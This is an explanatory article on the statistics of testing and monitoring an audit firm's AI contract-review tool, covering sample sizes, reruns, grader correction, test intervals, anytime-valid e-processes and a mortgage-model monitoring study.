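A test of 59 contracts is good at stopping bad tools, but it stops most good ones too. If the contract tool truly misses 3%, it is well within its tolerance but has only a 0.97⁵⁹, or about 17%, chance of a clean test. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, calls the general problem sampling risk, meaning that an auditor who tests only a sample may reach a different conclusion from one who tests everything. A larger sample reduces this risk.

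A larger sample also lets the firm allow some misses. For each number of allowed misses, the firm finds the smallest test that a tool with a 5% miss rate would pass at most 5% of the time. It can then calculate how often better tools would pass:

| Relevant contracts tested | Misses allowed | Passes if the true rate is 1% | Passes if it is 2% | Passes if it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% | 17% |
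| 124 | 2 | 87% | 55% | 28% |
| 208 | 5 | 98% | 76% | 41% |
| 601 | 21 | over 99% | over 99% | 80% |

If a tool misses 3% of relevant contracts, the smallest test that gives it an 80% chance of passing has 601 relevant contracts and allows 21 misses. To find 601, auditors would have to read about 15,000 randomly chosen contracts, as many as the tool handles in six weeks. A firm might do that once, before it approves the tool, but it could hardly do it every quarter.

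A more accurate tool needs far fewer test cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans for a system that fails about half as often as its tolerance allows. For the contract tool, that would be a miss rate of 2.5%, which would give it an 80% chance of passing a test of 361 relevant contracts that allows up to 11 misses. At a miss rate of 1%, 124 contracts are more than enough. A firm whose tool has a miss rate just below the tolerance may do better to spend the testing money on improving the tool.

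Comparing two systems takes larger samples than checking one against a tolerance. In Kaur's calculations, if a model produces no harmful output on 299 prompts, a tester can claim that it produces harmful output at most 1% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% rate, the tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. So the audit firm can know that both its old tool and a proposed replacement are within the tolerance without knowing which is better.

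### Repeated runs and related contracts

Because the tool can be inconsistent, a tester may want to run each contract several times. But repeat runs are no substitute for more contracts, because a tool that reads a contract correctly once will probably do so again. If the firm runs 60 contracts five times each and the tool never misses, the firm has 300 clean runs but only 60 contracts, which is too few to support a miss rate of "at most 1%".

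Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeated runs help by giving 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model's five runs either all succeeded or all failed on 79.7% of the problems. Treating every run as a separate case made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The researchers used a setting that keeps the randomness of the answers fairly low, and repetition should help more at higher settings.

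Kaur gives a standard rule of thumb for related cases. The equivalent number of independent cases is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Zhou and colleagues measured a median correlation of 0.744, so five runs per contract give a divisor of about 4, and 300 runs carry roughly as much information as 75 independent ones. The rule also applies to contracts that resemble each other, so a firm that needs 59 independent contracts can't take them all from its largest client. If 60 test contracts come from six clients, ten from each, a correlation of 0.1 reduces them to the equivalent of about 32.

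Counting reruns as new cases is most harmful when a firm compares two versions of a system. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) shows that a tester who counts this way can make a small chance difference look as statistically significant as they like by adding more runs.

A few reruns are useful because they show how much the answers vary, and two or three are enough. They also cost little compared with a new labelled contract. On their benchmark, Zhou and colleagues estimated that the best number of runs per case is about half the square root of the ratio of the cost of a new case to the cost of a run. If a labelled contract costs 100 times as much as a run, that means about five runs per contract.

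The firm should score the reruns to match how it uses the tool. In live work the tool reads each contract once, so a clause that it finds in four runs out of five counts as a fifth of a miss. Scoring the majority answer would test a system that combines several runs, which the firm doesn't use. Kaur describes a published result with this problem. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive single responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

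### Testing many limits at once

If each of the register's four tests has a 5% risk of a false pass, the risk of at least one false pass can approach 20%. The firm may have to correct for this, depending on how it uses the results.

If auditors may rely on the tool only after it passes all four tests, the firm doesn't need to correct for running several tests. It would go wrong only if a category over its tolerance passed its own test, and the chance of that is still at most 5%. But if auditors may rely on the tool for each category as soon as that category passes, the firm has four chances to make a mistake. Allowing each test a 1.25% risk keeps the total at or below 5%. The number of clean cases required then rises from 36 to 53 for scans, where the tolerance is 8%, and from 149 to 217 for ordinary contracts, where it is 2%.

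Requiring a pass on every entry can reject a good tool. If the tool has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it passes all four only 41% of the time. With ten tests, that falls to 11%. A larger test doesn't help when the observed miss rate equals the tolerance, as it does for ordinary contracts in the register (both are 2%), because the upper limit is always above the observed rate.

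The firm can test fewer cases if it demands 95% confidence only for the overall claim, which is the one it relies on, and uses the separate entries to locate problems. It can combine the two by sampling at random within each category and weighting the results by how common each category is, much as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* does for AI systems in general. Suppose that, after some improvement to scanning, the firm tests 100 relevant contracts of each kind and finds 6 misses among scans, 6 among split clauses, 8 among amendments and 2 among ordinary contracts. The raw total is 22 in 400, or 5.5%. In a normal month, however, 230 of the 400 relevant contracts are ordinary, so the weighted rate is 3.85%, or about 15 misses a month.

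The upper limit on that weighted rate is about 5.6%, so the tool still hasn't passed. The tool does best on ordinary contracts, but they are so common in real work that more than half of the uncertainty comes from them. The firm should therefore label more ordinary contracts next.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

So far, we have assumed that someone marks every answer correctly. If the tool writes a paragraph about each contract, a person has to judge whether the paragraph identifies the right clause. Firms can give that job to a second language model, but that model also makes mistakes.

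Two numbers describe such a grader. Its *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of the tool's real misses that it marks as misses. Its *specificity*, *c*, is the share of correct answers that it marks as correct. If the tool's true miss rate is *p*, the grader reports a miss rate of

*r* = *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*).

The first term is the real misses it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

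*p* = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in the equivalent form (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 reports that the contract tool failed in 8% of cases, the corrected failure rate is 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. The tool would fail on the raw figure but appears to pass on the corrected one. Most of the reported failures are false alarms, because the grader wrongly fails 5% of the correct answers, which far outnumber the incorrect ones.

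But the firm only knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a limited set of answers that people have also marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that adds this uncertainty. Written for a miss rate, and without the adjustments they make for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*a* + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*b*] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²,

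where *n* is the number of test cases, *a* the number of correct answers that people marked to check the grader, and *b* the number of misses they marked. Suppose the grader marked 600 contracts and people marked 100 answers of each kind. The standard error is then 2.8 percentage points, and the one-sided upper limit is about 8%. If careful people had marked all 600 contracts and found the same 3.5%, the limit would have been about 5%.

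Almost four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. If the true specificity were 0.93, the corrected rate would be 1.2%, and if it were 0.97, the rate would be 5.7%. The firm should therefore mostly check answers that the tool got right. Checking 1,000 of those instead of 100 lowers the upper limit to about 6%. To get it below 5%, the firm would also need more test contracts or a better grader.

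*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper. GPT-5.4 judged whether the items in each pair were similar. Measured against experts' answers for 164 pairs, it had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the researchers used those figures to correct its judgements. To account for uncertainty, they recalculated the result 10,000 times with resampled data. They had to assume that the grader was equally accurate on all the pairs. The audit firm would make the same assumption if it checked its grader on short contracts and then used it on long ones.

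When *s* + *c* − 1 is small, the grader barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable and its intervals can widen sharply. The paper also considers PPI++, an estimator that starts with the failure rate among the cases people marked and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's scores on those cases and on the others. Its estimates tend to vary less, but Lee and colleagues show that they can be biased when the two sets of cases differ. Filling the checking set with seeded errors makes the sets differ, so the Rogan–Gladen estimator is safer for a firm that does this.

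A grader can also miss so many failures that a reported rate of zero means almost nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader monitoring AI agents that handled transactions recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people had identified, and it reported no failures in the main batch. No formula can correct that zero without human labels. The audit firm should read some of the answers its grader has passed, particularly when the grader has passed all of them.

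### How long a failure stays hidden

Test rounds also have to be frequent enough that one comes soon enough after something goes wrong. Safety engineers have the same problem with equipment that sits idle until an emergency. A shut-off valve can stick open without anyone noticing, so engineers operate it at fixed intervals to check that it still works. They call this a proof test. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes the international standard for the process industries, which requires engineers to calculate the interval.

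*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives the usual calculation. If hidden failures arise at a rate λ and the tests are *T* apart, the equipment is in a failed state for an average fraction λ*T*/2 of the time. This is because a failure is equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test reveals it. The formula is an approximation that works when λ*T* is small.

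For the contract tool, a "failure" could be any change that pushes the miss rate over the tolerance. Suppose this happens once every 24 months on average. With quarterly tests, λ*T*/2 is 3/48, so the tool has an undetected failure about 6% of the time. The risk is highest just before a test, when the chance that the tool has already failed is 1 − e^(−3/24), or about 12%. Monthly tests reduce these figures to 2% and 4%. The firm can also calculate the test interval from the risk it will accept. To keep the average at 1%, it would have to test about every two weeks (0.48 months).

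The formula assumes that the test is quick and that repair follows almost immediately. If auditors need a month to label the contracts in a quarterly test round, a failure lasts two and a half months on average instead of one and a half, and the tool is in a failed state about 10% of the time. For this firm, getting the labels back sooner would help almost as much as testing more often.

It also assumes that the test would reveal any failure. In an example from HSE, a valve fails 0.016 times a year, counting all kinds of failure, and the operators can test it fully only when the plant shuts down every four years, so its average probability of being in a failed state is 0.032. A partial test every three months detects only some kinds of failure but reduces the figure to 0.015. Even an hourly partial test could not reduce it below 0.014, because the other kinds would still go undetected until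 the shutdown.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, call the share of hidden failures that a test can reveal the test's coverage. Suppose the tests in the limitation register can reveal 80% of failures and the firm runs them every month. The other 20% come from limits not yet listed and are found only when auditors label a fresh random sample of ordinary contracts once a year. The known kinds of failure then contribute 1.7% and the unknown kinds 5%, for a total of 6.7%, which is slightly worse than a quarterly test with full coverage. Monthly tests with planted clauses therefore can't replace audits of ordinary contracts.

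### Counting the contracts missed before detection

HSE restricts the proof-test formula to systems that face a demand no more than once a year, because the aim is to find the fault before the next emergency. The contract tool faces 10,000 demands a month, so by the time a test reveals a failure, the tool has already missed contracts, and the firm needs to know how many.

Clinical laboratories are in the same position. Their machines analyse patients' samples all day, and staff periodically check the machines with a control sample whose correct result they know. Curtis Parvin introduced a model in 2008 that counts the wrong results a laboratory sends out before it notices a fault. *The impact of QC frequency on patient results* (Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin, 2008) illustrates the model with two laboratories that follow identical procedures and run their controls every morning. One handles 100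 patients a day and the other 200. If a serious fault develops at midday, the first will produce 50 bad results before the next check and the second 100.

In the model, the expected number of additional wrong results is the increase in the probability of error multiplied by the number of results that go out while the fault lasts. If a fault raises the contract tool's miss rate from 3% to 15%, and the tool handles 400 contracts a month, the expected increase is 48 misses a month.

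If each quarterly test catches the fault with probability 0.8, the fault lasts an average of 1.5 months before the first test. Each test that misses it adds three months, and an average of 0.25 tests miss it, which adds 0.75 months. The fault therefore lasts 2.25 months on average, and the tool misses about 108 additional contracts. In general, the expected duration is *T*(1/*d* − 1/2), where *T* is the time between tests and *d* is the chance that a test catches the fault. Monthly tests would reduce the expected duration to 0.75 months and the additional misses to about 36.

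In the model, a firm can also do better with the same amount of labelling. If it can label 60 relevant contracts a quarter, it could test all 60 at once and raise an alarm at five or more misses, or test 20 a month and raise an alarm at two or more.

| Plan | Chance of catching a rise to 15% at each test | Additional missed contracts | False alarms a year at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 contracts every quarter | 96% | 78 | 0.14 |
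| 20 contracts every month | 82% | 34 | 1.4 |

Monthly tests more than halve the damage, but they raise a false alarm about every eight months instead of every seven years. That is usually worthwhile if the firm responds to an alarm by labelling more contracts, but not if it stops using the tool. Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin likewise recommend spreading control samples through the day's work, rather than grouping them, to limit the harm from large errors.

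Neither plan alone can show that the tool is within its 5% tolerance. If the tool misses one case in 20 in a month, its true miss rate could still be more than 20%. So the firm needs a large test to establish that the tool is within tolerance, and small, frequent tests to notice when something has gone badly wrong. If it also rechecks the running total each month, it needs statistical methods designed for checking data repeatedly as it comes in.

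A laboratory can also hold back results until the next control sample comes out right. The audit firm can do something similar, because it doesn't have to sign its opinion on a client's accounts on the day the tool reads a contract. If the firm keeps each quarter's findings provisional until the closing test, only faults that the test doesn't detect can affect its opinions. The 108 additional misses then fall to about 22, although the firm has to re-examine the quarter's contracts whenever the tool fails a test.

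Moderate faults do the most damage under this arrangement, because small ones cause few errors and the next test usually catches large ones. If the firm holds its findings until each monthly test of 20 contracts, a fault that raises the miss rate to 15% causes about 6 additional misses on average, while one that raises it to only 6% causes about 19 because the tests take much longer to catch it. The firm should therefore try its testing plan against faults only slightly over the tolerance as well as large ones.

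### Testing by the calendar or by the workload

For most of their history, laboratories ran quality control tests at fixed time intervals. Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams, in *Frequency of QC Testing*, quote the US rule, which requires laboratories to test control samples at least once on each day that they test patients. Under such a rule, a laboratory that handles 10,000 samples a day may test its controls no more often than one that handles 20, as Westgard QC's *Chronic Questions on QC Frequency* points out.

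An audit firm that tests every quarter regardless of its workload has much the same problem. Many companies close their accounts at the end of December, so the firm may read far more contracts in January than in July. If it reads 1,000 relevant contracts in a month instead of 400, the same fault causes 120 additional misses that month instead of 48.

The firm can set its interval by volume instead. Suppose it will accept an average of 20 additional misses from a fault that raises the miss rate by 12 percentage points. If *N* is the number of relevant contracts between tests and each test catches the fault with probability 0.8, the expected number of additional misses is 0.12 × *N* × 0.75, or 0.09*N*. The firm should therefore test after about every 220 relevant contracts, which is every 16 or 17 days in a normal month and about once a week in a busy January.

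Calendar tests are still worth keeping to limit the time between tests, because a supplier's change can make a tool worse during a quiet period. Srivastava combines regular reviews with tests triggered by changes. Srivastava suggests retesting safeguards at intervals from a month for the most dangerous failures to a year for the least, but describes these as illustrative defaults, with no data behind them. The audit firm would have more reason to trust an interval derived from its own volume and tolerance.

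### Limits of the analogy

Engineers can estimate how often a type of valve fails from thousands of valves, but an audit firm has only one contract tool and may have seen it fail once. If it failed once in 24 months, the 95% confidence interval for the average time between failures runs from about 4 months to 79 years. With quarterly tests, the tool would spend 28% of its time in a failed state at the short end of that range and less than 0.2% at the long end. The 6% above therefore only illustrates how the test interval matters, and the firm should repeat the calculation with several failure rates before choosing a test interval. Pooling records with other users of the same tool would narrow the range, though they would have to agree on what counts as a failure.

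That agreement is difficult because an AI system rarely stops working altogether. A valve either closes or doesn't, but the contract tool might go from missing 3% to missing 6%, or might fail only on one client's contracts. Parvin's model allows for faults of different sizes, but Schmidt, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Precision quality control*, criticize it for treating every size as equally likely and for assuming that nothing else changes until someone finds the first fault. They had found that the second assumption produced implausible results, and they propose a model in which a faulty system can keep changing. The contract tool needs such a model because its supplier may release a second update before anyone notices a fault caused by the first.

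Software also doesn't become more likely to fail as it ages. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that engineers developed the proof-test measure mainly for hardware, which may fail at any time and then stay broken until somebody tests it. Software with a design fault fails on some inputs and succeeds on others, however old it is. If nothing about the contract tool or its contracts changed, the firm would have no reason to repeat its tests just because months had passed.

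Some of the changes that make the tool worse, such as a new model or a new client, happen on dates the firm can know in advance. The firm should test on those dates, and base the interval between its regular tests on the changes that nobody announces.

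## Monitoring error rates when correct answers are available

Between test rounds, the audit firm can *monitor* its tool by measuring how well it does on live work. Suppose auditors read a random tenth of each month's contracts in full, including ones the tool did not flag, without seeing what it decided. That is 1,000 contracts, of which about 40 contain a relevant clause. With only 40, the measured miss rate varies a lot from month to month by chance. If the tool steadily misses 3%, the auditors will find no misses in about 30% of months and three or more misses (at least 7.5%) in about 12% of months. If the firm stopped using the tool after every month with three or more misses, it would stop a good tool more than once a year on average.

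So the firm should combine the evidence from many months. It will also want to check the running total often, because a tool that has gone wrong keeps missing contracts until someone notices. The usual statistical tests don't allow both.

### Why weekly significance tests produce false alarms

An ordinary significance test starts from a hypothesis, such as "the tool misses at most 5%". The tester calculates the *p-value*, the probability of results at least as bad as those observed if the tool misses exactly 5%, and rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05. A tester who fixes the number of contracts in advance and tests once has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis.

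If a firm tests every week using only that week's contracts, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Testing the running total each week lowers this chance, because each total shares most of its data with the one before, but the chance is still above 5%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulates a school district that tries out a reading app with no effect. The district checks the scores after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05. It wrongly concluded that the app had an effect in 37.6% of 20,000 simulated studies, compared with 5.1% when it tested only once, at the end. More frequent checks raise the false-alarm rate further, and in theory it reaches 100% if testing can go on for long enough (*Always Valid Inference*, 2015).

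Clinical trials deal with this by planning a few early looks at the data and setting a stricter threshold for each. That works only if nobody looks at other times. An audit firm can't promise that, because someone would check the latest figures after a client complained or a rumour spread about the supplier.

### A running score of evidence

*Anytime-valid* methods keep their guarantee however often people check the results and whenever they stop. They are easiest to understand as a bet. Someone starts with one unit of money and bets, contract after contract, against the claim that the tool misses at most 5%. If the claim is true, the odds give the bettor no expected gain, so a large fortune is evidence that the claim is false.

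Statisticians call this running fortune an *e-process*. It is a score *E*ₜ that is never negative and, if the claim is true, has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only the results so far, including "stop when it looks bad".

The firm has to choose which miss rate to bet on. Suppose it worries most about a rise to 15%. For each relevant contract the auditors read, the firm multiplies the score by the probability of the result (a miss or a catch) at a 15% miss rate, divided by its probability at 5%. A miss multiplies the score by 0.15/0.05 = 3, and a catch multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1, so the bet is fair. At 3%, the average multiplier is 0.96, so the firm loses on average.

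The alarm level comes from Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939. If the claim is true, the chance that the score *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α:

P(*E*ₜ ≥ 1/α for some *t*) ≤ α.

For α = 5%, the alarm level is 20. If the bettor had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 units, they could plan to stop there and would end up, on average, with more than the one unit they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. So the firm can update the score after every contract for as long as it uses the tool, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-process with the same alarm level raised false alarms in 2.2% of studies.

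The score reaches 20 if the tool misses 4 of the first 16 relevant contracts, 5 of the first 27 or 6 of the first 38. Logarithms make it easier to estimate how long this takes on average, because they turn multiplication into addition. At a true miss rate of 15%, each contract adds an average of 0.15 ln 3 + 0.85 ln(0.85/0.95), or about 0.07, to the logarithm of the score. The alarm level is ln 20, or about 3.0, so the alarm takes about 43 relevant contracts, which is just over a month of reading. The true average is nearer 50, because the miss that sets off the alarm usually takes the score well past 20. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses such scores to stop AI agents that are heading for a wrong answer, and reports that no other e-process grows faster on average when the bettor has guessed the alternative correctly.

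A test that allows checking at any time is less likely to detect a real effect by a given sample size than a test planned for that size. When Patra and Jha gave the reading app a small real effect, their e-process had detected it in 21% of studies by 200 pupils per group. A test planned for that number would have detected it in 52%. The firm should therefore keep its scheduled test rounds, with their fixed sample sizes, and use the running score in between.

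The guarantee also holds only if the auditors draw contracts in random order from the whole month's intake. If they work through one client at a time, a client with unusual contracts could produce a run of misses and set off the alarm even though the tool misses less than 5% overall.

### Why no alarm is not a pass

If the score stands at 0.3 after a year, the firm knows only that it hasn't shown the tool to be bad. The tool could still have a miss rate of 8%. At that rate the score tends to shrink, because the results look more like those of a tool that misses 5% than one that misses 15%. The score tends to grow only when the true miss rate is above about 9.2%. A tool that misses 8% has less than a one-half chance of ever setting off this alarm.

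The firm can reduce this problem by splitting its stake, putting half a unit on 15% and half on 8%, and raising the alarm when the two scores add up to 20. A rise to 15% then takes about 53 relevant contracts to detect instead of 43, and a rate of 8% takes about 460, or more than eleven months. Any method takes a long time to detect a small excess, because the results differ little from those at an acceptable error rate.

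To justify reliance, the firm needs evidence against the opposite claim, that the tool misses 5% or more. It can keep another score that bets on a good miss rate, such as 2%. Each miss multiplies this score by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, and each catch multiplies it by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. If the score reaches 20, the firm has shown with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. With no misses, this takes 97 relevant contracts, compared with 59 for a test that the firm plans in advance and checks only once. If the tool really misses 2%, the firm needs about 250 relevant contracts, or six months. If the tool misses 3%, betting on 3% would work better, but the firm would still need about 610 contracts, or fifteen months.

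The same reasoning gives a running range for the miss rate. A *confidence sequence* is a series of ranges *C*₁, *C*₂, … such that

P(the true rate is in *C*ₜ for every *t*) ≥ 1 − α.

A 95% confidence sequence gives a range for the true error rate at each look at the data, with a 95% chance that all the ranges contain it. An ordinary 95% confidence interval offers that assurance for only one planned look. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains how to build a confidence sequence. The statistician keeps a running score of the evidence against each possible rate, and the range at any time consists of the rates whose scores have never reached 20.

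If the whole range lies above 5%, the tool has failed. If the whole range lies below 5%, the monitoring data justify relying on the tool. If the range includes 5%, the data support neither conclusion, and the firm still depends on its last full test. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses the same rule to certify explanations of how neural networks work internally. The tester keeps collecting results until the relevant end of the range passes the required level.

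People who search for a system's weak spots need to be even more careful about what a pass means. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, keep one score for evidence that some sizeable group of cases falls below a required accuracy and another for evidence that the auditor's strategy will not find such a group. If neither score reaches its threshold, the audit is inconclusive. They tried the method on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories, so an auditor who looked in the wrong categories could easily miss the problem. In simulations, auditors with weak strategies often passed systems that had a real weakness. These passes were mathematically correct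 because they applied only to the strategies used, but a reader could easily take them to mean that a system had no weak spots.

The audit firm must also exclude from its running score any misses it finds by deliberately looking for them, since the 5% claim is about all relevant contracts.

### How a good record delays the next alarm

If a score starts at 1 and is never reset, it becomes slower to detect a later rise in errors the longer the tool performs well. At a true miss rate of 2%, the logarithm of the score against "at most 5%" falls by about 0.087 per relevant contract. After a year at that rate, or 480 contracts, the logarithm is near −42, and the score is less than a billionth of a billionth. If the supplier then installs a bad update and the miss rate jumps to 15%, the score takes about 640 contracts, or sixteen months, to reach 20, compared with 43 contracts if the miss rate had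 been 15% from the start.

The remedy is to keep starting again. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, develop the general theory. If *L* is the multiplier for the latest result (3 or 0.895 for the contract tool), two ways to update the score *S* are

new *S* = *L* × max(old *S*, 1), and new *S* = *L* × (old *S* + 1).

The first version, known as CUSUM, raises any score below 1 to 1 before the next result. The second, known as Shiryaev–Roberts, adds 1 to the score before every result, which is equivalent to starting a new bet each time and adding up all the bets. Shin and colleagues generally recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version because, with the same alarm level, it never detects a change later than CUSUM does.

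Adding new money weakens the guarantee, however, because a bettor who gets a new unit for every contract will eventually reach 20 even if the tool is fine. The guarantee is now a minimum *average run length*, the average time until a false alarm. With an alarm level of 20 and a new unit for every contract, that minimum is 20 relevant contracts, or about two weeks, though the real average is usually longer. The firm would do better to add one unit at the start of each month and set the alarm level at 60. The average time until a false alarm would then be at least five years.

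The firm can also keep the original guarantee of at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over all time by adding a smaller amount each month. It could add 1/2 in the first month, 1/6 in the second, 1/12 in the third and 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)) in month *j*. The total never exceeds 1, so Ville's inequality still applies with an alarm level of 20. Shin and colleagues point out that the delay then grows with the logarithm of the date of the change, since later bets start with less money. The table compares the options for a tool that misses 2% for a year and then 15%, assuming the change comes at the start of a month.

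| Monitor | Promise about false alarms | Relevant contracts until the alarm | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit at the start, alarm at 20 | At most a 5% chance, ever | 640 | 16 |
| Shrinking monthly additions, alarm at 20 | At most a 5% chance, ever | 117 | 3 |
| One unit a month, alarm at 60 | At least five years on average | 58 | 1.5 |

The shrinking version looks like a good default for a firm that can't tolerate many false alarms. Even if the tool goes wrong after five years, the alarm comes only about 160 contracts, or four months, later. A firm that responds to an alarm by reading a few hundred more contracts can use the faster version.

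The evidence in the tool's favour also becomes outdated. The calculation assumes a constant miss rate, so once a score has shown that the rate is below 5%, that result stands even if the rate later changes. The firm therefore needs to restart this score as well, say every six months, and rely only on recent passes. It should fix the starting dates in advance, because otherwise it could always start just after the last miss.

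### Where risk monitoring came from

The idea of applying these methods to machine-learning systems in use goes back to *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021). The paper proposed testing for an increase in *risk*, the average of whatever error measure the user cares about. Earlier monitors mostly raised an alarm when the data changed in any way, even though many changes do no harm. If the audit firm's clients all switch to a new font, for example, the inputs have changed, but the tool may read them just as well.

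Their procedure compares live work with the original test:

1. From a labelled test sample, calculate an upper limit *U* on the model's original error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the increase that would be acceptable.
3. As correct answers come in, keep updating an anytime-valid lower limit *L*ₜ on the error rate in use.
4. Raise the alarm when *L*ₜ > *U* + ε.

If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds if the cases are independent and the errors have a maximum size, as they do when each contract is either a miss or a catch. The inputs can otherwise drift in any way.

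Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits, with an alarm for a 10-point rise in errors. They distorted the images in several ways, but only sideways or vertical shifts consistently caused enough errors to set off the alarm. These shifts probably look the mildest to a person, so someone inspecting the images would have worried about the wrong distortions. They also tried repeating an ordinary test and dividing the permitted false alarms among the repetitions. This gave looser limits than their method because it doesn't account for how much data the repeated tests share.

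Suppose the audit firm uses the procedure unchanged, its approval test found 12 misses in 601 relevant contracts (2%), and it would accept a rise of 3 percentage points. The upper limit *U* on the original rate is about 3.5%, so the alarm would sound only once the firm had evidence that the rate exceeded 6.5%. The procedure also works with a fixed threshold, which is better here because the firm's claim concerns a 5% miss rate rather than a change from the tool's original rate.

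When the error rate drifts, *L*ₜ is a limit on the average rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can again hide a recent decline. If a tool misses 2% of the first 480 relevant contracts and then starts missing 15%, it has to process another 144 before even its true average exceeds 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas likewise suggest starting a new test at each point in time to detect such changes.

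Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended the method to models that keep adapting to new data while in use. They attribute each answer's score to the version of the model that gave it, and the guarantee still holds. The alarm then applies to the performance of the whole series of versions, which is what a firm wants to monitor if its supplier updates the model without telling anyone.

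### Mortgage models and the meaning of an alarm

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (April 2026) observed that nobody had yet applied anytime-valid methods to judging the evidence used in governance. A later study, Xu's *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), comes close because it monitored a kind of model that banks have to review regularly. These models predict which homeowners will repay their mortgages early, usually to refinance after interest rates fall.

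Such a model gives every loan a probability of early repayment each month. If far more people repay early than it predicted, there are two possible explanations. All the loans may have become more likely to be repaid early, in which case the bank can raise every prediction. Or the link between predictions and outcomes may have weakened, so that loans with high predictions are no longer much more likely to be repaid early than loans with low ones, and the model needs a review. Xu writes the true log-odds of early repayment as α + βθ, where θ is the model's predicted log-odds. The *level* α moves all the loans together, and the *slope* β measures the strength of the link.

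Xu tests the slope without knowing the level by taking the number of early repayments as given and looking at which loans were repaid. Suppose 300 of 20,000 loans end early in some month. The probability that it was those particular 300 is proportional to e^(β*T*), where *T* is the sum of their values of θ. The level affects every possible group of 300 equally, so it cancels out. A wave of refinancing can therefore double the number of repayments without affecting the evidence about the slope. The contract tool's score has a similar property. Only relevant contracts change it, so if a new client doubles the number of relevant contracts and the miss rate stays the same, the number of misses will double without causing an alarm.

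The data came from Freddie Mac, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders, and cover 1.3 million loans made between 1999 and 2024, with 69.3 million monthly records. Xu followed a model that was retrained every January and frozen models that were never updated. Xu held back the data from January 2016 to August 2025 until the analysis was set.

In those held-out years, the level alarm first went off in January 2018 for both the retrained model and a model frozen in 2015. The main slope test, an e-process with an alarm level of 20, never raised an alarm for either. Xu also compared confidence sequences started in different months and raised an alarm when no single slope was consistent with all of them. That alarm went off for the frozen model in April 2018, when the link weakened, and for the retrained model in August 2019, in a supplementary run. In simulations with a constant slope, such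 alarms occurred in about 4% of runs for the retrained model and 2% for the frozen one, so neither alarm is likely to be due to chance.

The frozen model's link to outcomes changed, but Xu did not show that it fell below the tolerance, a slope of 0.646. The estimated slope for the whole period was 0.760, with a range from 0.740 to 0.778. That range is entirely above the tolerance, which would be positive justification if the slope were constant, as the estimate assumes, but the April 2018 alarm is evidence that it was not. The direction of an alarm can also be misleading. The retrained model's August 2019 alarm indicated a stronger link, yet the average slope was slightly lower afterwards than before.

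Xu also estimated how much of the ordinary monthly variation in accuracy would occur without any change in the link. The measure was AUC, which banks often track and which shows how well a model ranks the loans that end early above the others. Xu's simulation kept each month's real loans and real number of repayments but drew at random which loans ended early, using the same slope every month. For the retrained model, the simulated variance in monthly AUC was 78% of the real variance in 2004–2015 and 70% in the held-out years. So most of the rises and falls a bank would have seen could have occurred without a change in the link. The uncertainty is large (the 95% intervals run from 57% to 100% and from 48% to 100%), and the method failed for the model frozen in 2015, where the simulated variance was 2.7 times the real one.

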